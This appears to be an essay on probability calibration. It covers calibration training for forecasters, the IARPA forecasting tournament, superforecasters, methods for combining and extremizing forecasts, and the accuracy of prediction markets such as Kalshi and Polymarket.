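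Random error can also explain part of the evidence on private information. If an economist accidentally forecasts too high this quarter, the forecast will have risen too much since last quarter and will probably be too high, just as if the economist had overreacted to news. But such accidents would not make forecast errors depend on last quarter's forecast or on the public figures printed on the survey form. Adam and colleagues found that the errors depended on both, and Broer and Kohlhas found a similar link with public figures.

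## Training people to give calibrated probabilities

Some overconfidence remains after allowing for random error and unfair questions, and warnings and rewards do little to remove it. In calibration training, people practice stating their beliefs as probabilities, see how those probabilities compare with what happened, and learn a few rules for choosing better ones.

### What a trainee does

A typical course starts with a quiz of questions with two possible answers. The trainee answers each one and gives a probability, from 50% to 100%, that her answer is right. A computer groups her answers by the probability she gave and plots the share that were right in each group. This graph is her calibration curve. If she was right as often as she claimed, the points lie on a diagonal line. If she was right only 60% of the time when she said 90%, that point falls well below the line. An instructor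 explains the graph, usually advising her to give probabilities near 100% less often, and she takes another quiz.

Some courses also teach people how to work out how sure they are. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), describe a commercial course that uses imaginary bets. A trainee who says she is 80% sure of an answer chooses between two games. In one she wins $1,000 if her answer is right, and in the other she spins a wheel that gives her an 80% chance of winning $1,000. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 80% sure, so she lowers her number and chooses again until she has no preference. The course also tells trainees to assume their answer is wrong and explain why, which may help people who think of too few ways to be wrong.

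Most courses for forecasters begin with the base rate. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Iraq in 2003. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons, and about 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the Middle East the figure was 3 out of 18 countries, or 17%. American intelligence agencies thought it highly probable that Iraq had such weapons, and Chang and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had considered any of these base rates.

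The trainee then adjusts for the particular case. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds, because the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. A base rate of 17% means odds of 1 to 5, and a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. To go from 17% to 90%, an analyst needs evidence that is 45 times as likely if Iraq has the weapons as if it does not. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, which justified going well above 17%. But a defector's story, or a purchase of equipment that also has civilian uses, is much weaker than the evidence needed to reach 90%.

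A forecaster updates her forecast as news arrives and the deadline approaches, usually in small steps. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a question, opened on 1 September 2011, about whether a deadly confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and gradually lowered their forecasts. If such clashes are equally likely at any time, a 20% chance over four months becomes 11% with two months left and 5% with one month left.

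On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on the 0-to-2 scale, as bad as forecasting 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31. This does not show that the trained forecasters reasoned badly, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock said that forecasters sometimes lowered their probabilities too quickly as a deadline approached and scored very badly when something happened at the last minute.

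Trainees also average several estimates, which may come from other people, from a model and a poll, or from themselves on two different days. If the true chance is 30% and a trainee's two estimates are 20% and 45%, their average of 32.5% is closer to the truth than either one. Averaging helps less when all the estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### Early laboratory training

In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff ran one of the most intensive experiments on calibration training. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, report that the participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, they saw their calibration curves and scores and discussed them for five to ten minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, and most of the improvement seems to have come from the first session. They did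 not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, probably because a calibration curve contains no information about the subject of the questions.

Stone and Opel tested calibration and knowledge separately. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 psychology students who knew little about art. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. One group then saw their own calibration curves and received advice on them. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. All the students then judged 100 new slides. In each set, half the slides were hard and half easy.

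| Group | Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | Correct, hard slides | Correct, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 56% → 58% | 73% → 75% |
| Art lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 57% → 71% | 74% → 81% |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 58% → 60% | 75% → 79% |

Feedback cut the students' overconfidence on the hard slides by almost half, but it made them slightly underconfident on the easy ones. The lecture made students more accurate but also more confident, so their overconfidence did not fall on the hard slides and grew on the easy ones.

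Both groups began with Brier scores of about 0.29 on the hard slides, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. After training, the group that got feedback scored 0.26, still worse than answering 50%, while the group that heard the lecture scored 0.23. For people who know almost nothing about a subject, half an hour of learning about it may help more than half an hour of learning about their own overconfidence.

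Moore and colleagues say that early training experiments produced gains that faded and did not carry over well to other tasks. Stone and Opel's experiment can't show whether gains fade, because each student attended a single two-hour session.

### Weather forecasters and fast feedback

Weather forecasters' work gives them something like calibration training hundreds of times a year, because they soon see whether it rained. Kelly and Mandel note that racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who are also well calibrated, learn the outcomes quickly too.

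It is less clear which kind of feedback improves calibration. Outcome feedback tells people whether each answer was right. Performance feedback, such as a calibration curve, compares their confidence with their accuracy over many answers. Outcome feedback did not help in the experiments that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites. Kelly and Mandel cite other experiments in which it did help, and some in which it made people underconfident or encouraged hindsight bias.

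The results may be weak partly because a single outcome contains little information about calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that researchers often need 100 or more judgments to estimate one person's miscalibration. A weather forecaster makes that many within a few months, but a specialist on military coups may not see 100 of her forecasts resolved in a career, so she would learn slowly even from honest and prompt feedback.

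### Giving a probability to every outcome

The format in which forecasters state their uncertainty can also affect their overconfidence. A forecaster asked for a 90% range can start from her best guess and extend the range too little in each direction. In 2010 Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge tested a format that divides all possible values into intervals. Forecasters give a probability for each interval, and the probabilities must add up to 100%.

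Suppose an economist thinks about next year's growth in this way:

| Growth | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0 to 1% | 15% | 25% |
| 1 to 2% | 30% | 55% |
| 2 to 3% | 25% | 80% |
| 3 to 4% | 12% | 92% |
| Above 4% | 8% | 100% |

A researcher can work out the economist's 80% range from the table. It runs from zero growth, where the running total reaches 10%, to about 3.8% growth, where the total reaches 90%. The economist never had to choose the ends of the range, and she had to consider a recession even if she would not have thought of one herself.

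Moore and colleagues report that this format improves calibration and reduces the inflated probabilities that people give when they focus on a single outcome. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, people also can't repeat the mistake that experts made when they judged separate scenarios for the break-up of Canada.

Asking forecasters to put a probability in every box does not remove overconfidence, because they can still put too much in one of them. The Survey of Professional Forecasters uses a version of this format, and its economists are still too sure about growth more than a year ahead. The people who drew bars for commuting times also used a version of it, and they overstated the chance of their favoured ranges by 10 percentage points.

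### The IARPA tournament

IARPA's forecasting tournament, which began in September 2011, tested whether people could learn to make better numerical forecasts of world events. Five university-based research teams each recruited their own forecasters, chose their own methods, and sent IARPA a daily probability for every open question. IARPA compared the teams by their Brier scores.

The Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Moore, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits its success to training, teamwork, prediction markets, selecting the best forecasters and better ways of combining forecasts. Because the project used all of these methods, its victory does not show that training works. But the researchers' randomised experiments among their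 own forecasters provide much better evidence about each method.

The forecasters were volunteers recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed at least a bachelor's degree and completed about two hours of tests and other preparation. Those who made enough forecasts received $150 for the first year and $250 for later years, regardless of their accuracy. Most spent several hours a week on the questions, and some spent more than ten. The questions included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office and who would be the next pope.

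The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team, and to receive training or not. People completed the training online in about an hour, before their first forecast. It covered base rates, averaging, statistical models and common biases, and it warned against both overconfidence and excessive caution. Trainees also answered quiz questions, said how sure they were, and found out how accurate they had been.

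Teams had about 15 members, who communicated only through a website. The researchers encouraged members to give reasons for their forecasts, share information and challenge one another, but teams did not have to agree on a probability. Forecasters in all four groups gave probabilities for every possible outcome, could change them at any time, and saw Brier scores on a leaderboard.

### What training and teams changed

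Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. They compared the probabilities forecasters gave to the outcomes they thought most likely with how often those outcomes happened.

| Group | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
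| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of training cut overconfidence by about half for people working alone and by three-quarters for people in teams. Most of the reduction came from lower confidence. Among people working alone, training lowered average confidence by 1.4 points and raised the share of correct forecasts by 0.8 points. Working in teams made people more accurate and slightly more confident. Untrained teams were not clearly less overconfident than untrained people working alone, because the gap between them could be due to chance.

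Mellers and colleagues studied the first two years and found that training improved both calibration and resolution, so it did more than make people cautious. In the second year, among people working alone, the average Brier score for forecasts in a question's first week was 0.42 with training and 0.46 without, on the 0-to-2 scale. Both groups improved as the deadlines approached, but the trained group was still slightly ahead in the last week, with 0.24 against 0.26.

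The good results for teams are surprising, because discussion often makes groups more extreme and more confident. Moore and colleagues suggest that these teams were different because their members were not friends or coworkers and had no reason to work together except to be accurate. Mellers and colleagues found that people who posted more comments in their teams were also more accurate, although this may be because keener forecasters comment more.

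Overconfidence also varied widely among untrained people working alone, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, more than twice the average. If individual results follow a bell curve, about a third of these people were underconfident, though chance accounts for some of the spread. Telling everyone to be less sure would have made that third worse calibrated.

### Forecasts of total certainty

The remaining overconfidence came mostly from extreme forecasts. People said they were 100% sure in 7.8% of all forecasts. Those forecasts came true 84% of the time, while forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time.

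Timing explains part of this overconfidence. Mellers and colleagues found that 100% forecasts came true about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% when made in the last fifth. They attribute the difference to forecasters not updating. Someone who says 100% in the first week and never returns to the question doesn't use the months of news that follow.

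Forecasts made with 100% certainty had an average Brier score of 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the forecasters had said 84% each time instead, the average would have improved to 0.13.

### Experience without improvement

Tournament forecasters did not become better calibrated with each year of scores, as they should have if fast feedback is what makes weather forecasters well calibrated. Moore and colleagues found that people with three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. The forecasters were well calibrated from the start, even without training.

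The kind of feedback forecasters received may explain this lack of change. A Brier score on a leaderboard combines calibration, resolution and the difficulty of the questions. A forecaster whose score worsens can't tell whether she has been too sure, too vague or unlucky, whereas a calibration curve would show whether she was overconfident or underconfident. Another possibility, which Moore and colleagues call speculation, is that people improved with experience while the effect of training faded, and the two changes cancelled out.

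Averaged over all the questions, confidence and accuracy both rose as a question's closing date approached and people learned more, and the gap between them stayed small. In the laboratory, by contrast, extra information often makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Moore and colleagues cite a study in which psychologists who read more of a patient's life history became more confident in their diagnoses but hardly more accurate.

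Moore and colleagues also compare their forecasters with meteorologists, who had an average Brier score of 0.13 when predicting the next day's rain. The tournament forecasters scored 0.14 in the last week of each question and 0.10 on the last day. The comparison is weak evidence that the two groups are equally skilled, because the events were so different, but the scores show that political forecasts can become quite accurate shortly before the outcome.

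### How long the training effect lasted

Chang and colleagues followed the training experiment for all four years of the tournament, analyzing people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a year. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were better by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Each tournament year lasted about nine months, and the trained group was ahead at both the beginning and the end of the year. The gains from an hour's training therefore lasted much longer than most laboratory studies could have detected.

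This is not quite evidence that the effect of one hour of training lasts for four years, because the researchers revised the course along the way and returning forecasters stayed in their original groups, so many had been trained under more than one version. Among people who were new that year, the gains from training were 10%, 3% and 7% in the second, third and fourth years. None of these gains is large enough to rule out chance on its own, because the groups of newcomers were small. Experience alone did not help here either, as untrained people who had taken part in earlier years did no better than untrained newcomers.

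Chang and colleagues also examined which parts of the course were useful. By the fourth year it taught ten principles, six about probability and four about politics, such as knowing the main people involved and their preferences. When trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could tick the principles they had used. Forecasts that cited base rates and comparison classes were the most accurate. The political principles made no clear difference to accuracy.

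That result is only a correlation. People may have cited base rates mainly on questions where a good base rate existed, and those questions may have been easier. Forecasts that cited post-mortems did badly, but Chang and colleagues point out that people usually hold post-mortems after a mistake. The researchers were also trying to win a tournament, so they tested the principles as a package instead of giving different parts to different people.

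Some of the benefit of training probably came from effort. In the third year, trained people made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained people, and people who returned to the same question more often were more accurate. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) also lists time spent thinking and frequent updating among the predictors of accuracy, along with intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. But Mellers and colleagues found that training still improved scores after they allowed for how early and how often people forecast.

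### Who and what the results cover

The forecasters were volunteers, 83% of them men and nearly two-thirds with some postgraduate education, and were not typical of the people whose forecasts matter most. Random assignment makes the comparison between trained and untrained volunteers fair, but it does not show that a finance minister or a television commentator would gain as much from training. Moore and colleagues add that their forecasters had less to gain from bold claims than people who sell books or appear in the media.

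Most of the questions were also settled within a year, and the researchers have no comparable evidence about training for forecasts of 10 or 25 years. Forecasters could apply the same principles to longer-range questions, but they would have to wait years to learn whether they were applying them well.

The volunteers also had little overconfidence for training to remove. Even those who worked alone without training were overconfident by only 4.3 points. Moore and colleagues report that the political experts in Tetlock's earlier project were overconfident by 12 points on average, and by more than 20 points on long-term questions in their own fields. On short-term questions outside their fields, they were overconfident by only about 3 points, much like the tournament volunteers.

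So it is hard to say what training would do for an expert who is overconfident by 20 points. If it halves the error, as it did in the tournament, she would still be overconfident by 10 points. If it lowers her confidence by a point or two, she would still be overconfident by 18 or 19. The experiment doesn't show which would happen, because few participants started that far from calibration.

### Skill or caution?

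Training that makes people less sure will improve the calibration of overconfident people, whether or not they learn to judge their own uncertainty. To tell whether they have learned this, researchers need people who are underconfident on some questions. Kelly and Mandel found such a case by accident.

Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took the commercial course with the imaginary bets, which lasts three to four hours. Before and after it, they answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger and gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities. Most took the second test within five days of finishing the course.

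The course substantially improved the analysts' ranges, which had been much too narrow. But the analysts were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. Averaged over both kinds of question, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. The final average was close to zero because ranges that were still too narrow offset true-or-false answers that were too cautious.

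Analysts who improved more on one kind of question did not improve more on the other. If they had become better at judging their own uncertainty, the two changes should probably have gone together. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence, and note that its examples dealt much more with overconfidence than underconfidence. The study had no untrained group, so some of the change could have come from taking a similar test twice. But that would not easily explain why the answers to true-or-false questions got worse.

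Tetlock says in the *Fireside Chat* that the Good Judgment Project tried to avoid this problem by teaching people to balance opposite errors, because "pushing people down just leads to underconfidence." The tournament results don't show whether this worked. The trained teams came close to calibration, but the untrained groups were overconfident on average, so simply making people more cautious would also have moved the averages toward calibration.

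### Automated training

Good calibration training is expensive if an instructor has to discuss each trainee's results. In *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023) replaced the instructor with automated, individual feedback and tested it on people predicting the results of baseball games. The charitable grantmaker Open Philanthropy describes in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments* a calibration game it developed for its staff and then released to the public.

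In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested an app with 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training, which took less than 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and accuracy. The researchers call the study exploratory, and football is a favourable subject because it has clear results every week and plenty of statistics.

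### Learning from a cautious AI

Trainees can also learn by watching another forecaster's probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which the other forecaster was an AI system. The 300 participants were novices who judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show cancerous cells.

Participants first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction after each one instead of the right answer. Finally, they judged 180 images with no help. The AI was right about 94% of the time, and every participant was told so. The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups that saw the same predictions in different forms.

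One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy and were therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the predicted cell type.

Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. The calibration term of the Brier score improved from 0.063 to 0.041 in that group and hardly changed in the others. Assuming these participants had no bias toward either answer, cells they called 90% likely to be cancerous would have been cancerous about 77% of the time by the end, up from about 65%. The well-calibrated AI did not help, perhaps because its probabilities were nearly always close to certainty and the novices were already too sure.

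The participants seem to have copied the AI's general level of certainty but not its judgment of which cells were difficult. Accuracy rose by about the same amount in all three groups, and resolution did not improve clearly more in the group that had seen the cautious AI than in the others. After the researchers corrected everyone's probabilities for overall overconfidence, answers from the last stage were only slightly more informative than those from the first, and the gain was no larger in that group.

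The experiment tested people once, in the same session, on one kind of image, so it does not show that the improvement lasts or carries over to forecasts. The cautious display's success also depended on who the learners were. Kelly and Mandel's analysts were already underconfident on true-or-false questions, and an overly cautious AI might have worsened their calibration.

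## Choosing and combining forecasters, including markets and AI systems

IARPA's volunteers were only slightly overconfident before training, and training reduced their overconfidence by only a few points. The Good Judgment Project also picked out its most accurate forecasters and combined many people's probabilities into one. These methods can produce a well-calibrated forecast even if no individual becomes better calibrated. They also work on betting market prices and the output of AI systems.

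### How the project chose its superforecasters

At the end of the tournament's first year, the researchers named the most accurate 2% of their forecasters, 60 people, superforecasters and put them into five teams of twelve. They added new top scorers in later years. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports how the superforecasters did.

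Part of any top score is luck, so people picked after one good year usually do worse in the next. The superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two more years, on hundreds of questions about many subjects. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that about 70% of superforecasters remained in the top 2% from one year to the next. Luck alone would have kept about 2% of them there, or one of the sixty. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary forecasters were about events 100 days away.

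Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy among the volunteers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* also found that the best forecasters thought of forecasting as a skill that takes practice and constant attention to the news. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2020) found that the most accurate forecasters changed their probabilities often and by small amounts, while weaker ones tended to stick to their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

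Intelligence alone does not explain the gap between superforecasters and ordinary volunteers. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the volunteers scored higher on tests of intelligence and knowledge than about 70% of the population, and the superforecasters higher than about 80%. Few of the millions of people in the top fifth would reach the top 2% of a forecasting tournament.

### Luck, effort or skill?

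Luck explains some of the superforecasters' first-year lead, but it cannot explain why the same people kept returning to the top. Tetlock and Gardner put the correlation between forecasters' results in consecutive years at about 0.65, so a group chosen for its lead over the average should keep about two-thirds of it. The superforecasters kept more than that, and their new teams are the most likely reason.

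Effort is harder to rule out as an explanation for superforecasters' accuracy. Superforecasters returned to their questions more often than others, and in the training experiment people who returned more often were more accurate. The researchers also put every superforecaster on an elite team instead of leaving a random half of the top scorers on ordinary teams, so no experiment separates what superforecasters brought with them from what the teams added. Mellers, Stone and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", which seems right.

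Whether a superforecaster's accuracy comes from talent or hard work matters when she gives an opinion off the top of her head, because a record earned with hours of work per week is weaker evidence about a ten-minute guess. It also matters on questions where more reading brings little new information, as is often true of events decades away.

### Less random error

A forecaster can improve by becoming less biased, finding better information, or reducing random error (noise). Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model to separate the three and applied it to the tournament. Reducing noise accounted for much of the gain from training, teamwork and selecting superforecasters. Much of superforecasters' lead therefore comes from consistency, and less than one might expect comes from noticing things that others missed.

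Random errors worsen a forecaster's expected Brier score even if they average to zero. A forecaster who reports p when the evidence justifies q has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). If her reports vary randomly around an average of q, the first term averages to the variance of her errors. Errors with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points therefore add 0.15² = 0.0225 to her score. This is about the gap between trained and untrained people in a question's first week, which was 0.04 on the 0-to-2 scale, or 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale used here.

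Random error can also make people look overconfident, so someone who becomes more consistent will look better calibrated even if her average confidence does not change.

The model has no direct measure of noise, so it counts variation in forecasts as noise when that variation is unrelated to outcomes. With only a few questions, variation caused by good evidence for an event that by chance did not occur would look the same, so the method needs many questions.

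Averaging forecasts reduces noise even if no forecaster improves. If five people's errors are independent, each with a variance of 0.0225, the variance of their average is a fifth as large, or 0.0045. In a later paper, *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators* (2023), Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise and does little to combine the different things that people know.

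### Why an average is too cautious

Suppose two coins lie under separate cups, and a prize is awarded only if both show heads. Ann looks at the first coin and Ben at the second. If Ann sees heads, she says the chance of a prize is 50%, and if she sees tails, she says 0%. Ben does the same with his coin. Both are perfectly calibrated, since a prize follows half of their 50% forecasts and none of their 0% forecasts.

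| What Ann and Ben see | How often | Average of their forecasts | How often the prize goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 25% | 50% | Always |
| One heads, one tails | 50% | 25% | Never |
| Both tails | 25% | 0% | Never |

The average of Ann's and Ben's forecasts is badly calibrated, since events given 50% always happen and events given 25% never do. Ann was right to say 50%, because she did not know what Ben had seen, but someone who has heard both knows more than either and has no reason to be so unsure. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved more generally, in *Combining probability forecasts*, that if calibrated forecasters give different probabilities, any weighted average of those probabilities is miscalibrated.

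The same effect helps explain why the average inflation forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters moved too little, even though individual economists overreacted.

Baron, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme*, add a second cause. Probabilities cannot go above 100% or below 0%. If the evidence justifies 95%, a careless forecaster can be too low by 40 points but too high by only 5, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. Taking the median, the middle forecast, avoids this problem but does not solve the one Ann and Ben have.

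### Extremizing

Extremizing means moving a combined probability away from 50% to allow for evidence that forecasters do not share. How far to move it depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

Suppose five people each start from 50%, look at some evidence, and arrive at 70%. If all five read the same newspaper article, the other four add nothing and the answer is still 70%. If each has a separate piece of evidence, the five pieces count separately. A move from 50% to 70% takes the odds from 1 to 1 to 7 to 3, so each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they give

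odds = (7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

which is a probability of 98.6%. Five people who each say 70% can therefore justify near-certainty.

Real forecasters fall between these extremes, since they read much of the same news but not all of it. A common rule is to average their log-odds and multiply the result by a fixed number:

combined log-odds = a × average log-odds

| Multiplier a | Combined probability | When it would be right for five people |
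|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | They all have the same evidence |
| 1.5 | 78.1% | |
| 2 | 84.5% | Together they have two separate pieces of evidence |
| 3 | 92.7% | Together they have three |
| 5 | 98.6% | Each has separate evidence |

Doubling the log-odds of a 70% forecast gives 84.5%, a hedge between 70% and 98.6%. If either of those is the right probability, publishing 84.5% makes the expected Brier score 0.02 worse than publishing the right one. Publishing 70% makes it 0.08 worse if 98.6% is right.

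Researchers usually choose the log-odds multiplier that would have worked best on past questions, which risks restoring the overconfidence they set out to remove. Suppose a team's average forecast is 95% and events like this do happen 95% of the time. Doubling the log-odds raises the forecast to 99.7%. The expected Brier score barely changes, but the expected logarithmic score gets about 50% worse, from 0.20 to 0.30. A multiplier taken from people who worked alone will be too large for a team whose members have already shared what they know, or for forecasters who are individually overconfident.

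The choice of 50% as the starting point can cause more error than the choice of multiplier. Suppose five people start from a base rate of 10% for a coup, and each finds evidence that raises the probability to 30%. If some of their evidence is separate, the combined figure should be above 30%. Doubling the log-odds lowers it to about 16%, because this method pushes forecasts away from 50%. Doubling the distance from the base rate, also in log-odds, gives 62%. Pushing away from 50% worked on the tournament's questions overall, but anyone who applies it to rare events should first check what base rate the forecasters started from.

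### Markets and polls

A prediction market combines forecasts through trade. On the American exchange Kalshi, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 70 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to make 10 cents on each one, so she buys, which pushes the price up. People usually read the price as the market's estimate of the event's probability. Traders who are sure of themselves can bet more, and those who are often wrong lose money and drop out. Polymarket works much the same way, but people around the world trade on it under pseudonyms. Manifold uses play money. Metaculus has no trading and combines the probabilities its members submit.

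The Good Judgment Project compared the two approaches in an experiment reported in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017). The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, and gave both groups 261 questions. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities of people working in teams were more accurate than the market prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. This advantage was largest early in long-running questions. A formula can therefore do much of what a market does, provided that somebody keeps the forecasters' records.

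Markets update quickly. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper that found Kalshi's forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions and other economic news were about as good as the surveys economists rely on. The New York Fed surveys large bond dealers every six weeks, while Kalshi's prices can change by the minute. But much of Kalshi's advantage in accuracy came from a single Federal Reserve meeting in September 2024, which is too little evidence to show that its traders are better forecasters.

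### A million resolved questions

In October 2026 a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published the largest test of these platforms so far in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, the team collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subjects, including elections, geopolitics and technology, with horizons from a few hours to several years.

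The forecasts were well calibrated overall. Events given a probability of p% happened "approximately p% of the time", according to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026). The forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when much of the information had yet to arrive. Accuracy improved as the deadline approached, mostly because traders became better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

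An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". That goes too far, because calibration alone does not show that anyone knows anything. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker makes this objection in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (2026).

Decker therefore compared Brier scores, which also reward resolution. The markets consistently beat every other forecast he tried, except those of other sports betting markets. On geopolitics they beat ViEWS, a system at Uppsala University that forecasts combat deaths. These results are better evidence than calibration that the prices contain information, although Decker cannot say which forecasts people would have used without the markets.

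A million forecasts also provide far less evidence than a million independent ones would, because hundreds of contracts may depend on one election night. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, and the Tel Aviv team found some that do.

### Conflict, technology and elections

NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of those involving elections. A government that treats the market price of a war contract as the probability of war will therefore tend to overestimate the risk.

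A market can overestimate the chance of war through underconfidence rather than overconfidence. If it gives 10% to events that happen 5% of the time, its prices are too close to 50%. Most contracts about wars probably concern events that are unlikely in any given month, so the overestimates may be mainly due to underconfidence.

One possible cause is that traders earn little by correcting small errors. Suppose a war has a 1% chance of starting within a year, but a contract that pays $1 if it starts sells for 5 cents. A trader who bets against it pays 95 cents for a 99% chance of receiving $1, so she expects to make about 4%. If a savings account pays 4%, she has no reason to bet, unless the platform pays interest on her stake. Prices on Kalshi also cannot go below one cent, so a risk of one in a thousand looks at least ten times as likely as it is.

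*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined calibration in different data, covering 64.7 million trades on 210,608 Kalshi contracts and 288.7 million trades on 218,000 Polymarket contracts. Le found that prices on political contracts were too close to 50%, so favourites won more often than their prices implied and outsiders less often. This is compatible with the Tel Aviv result, since prices can be too close to 50% and also too low on average. Suppose a market prices one group of election contracts at 30% and an equally large group at 75%, and 28% of the first group and 90% of the second come true. The prices are too close to 50% in both groups, and their average of 52.5% is below the 59% of contracts that come true.

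The US Senate elections of November 2026 fit this pattern, though they are weak evidence for it. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project and sells forecasts, compared the company's probabilities with Polymarket's prices on the day before the vote. Over 16 races, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. These scores assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still too close to call. If the Republican won, they would be 0.108 and 0.130. In Ohio, which the Democrat won, the superforecasters had given him an 85% chance and Polymarket 74%.

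Four races that Democrats won, in Iowa, Kansas, Michigan and Ohio, account for about 0.012 of the 0.015 gap. In each one, the superforecasters had given the Democrat the higher probability. They may have judged each race better, or they may only have leaned toward the party that did well that day. Sixteen races on one day are not enough evidence to tell which.

### Where markets are weak

Prediction markets seem to forecast disease outbreaks poorly. In May 2026, researchers found that infectious-disease markets did worse than simple baselines. In the same month, passengers on a cruise ship caught hantavirus, and Polymarket's price for the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year reached 19% before falling to 5%, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. One outbreak can't show that 19% was wrong, but traders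 who started from how often such outbreaks become pandemics would have needed very strong evidence to go that high.

Political markets have critics too. Researchers at Vanderbilt University used Brier and logarithmic scores to measure the accuracy of every political market on Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket in the last five weeks of the 2024 American election. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that a Kalshi spokesman dismissed their method and said calibration was the right test. Kalshi has a reason to prefer calibration, since its prices do well on that measure.

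In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (2026), Servan-Schreiber analysed the 1,141 markets resolved since 2014 on Hypermind, a smaller French platform. The average calibration error was under 1 percentage point, and the Brier scores were about 46% better than chance. Hypermind was evaluating its own markets, but the result suggests that a market does not need billions of dollars to be calibrated.

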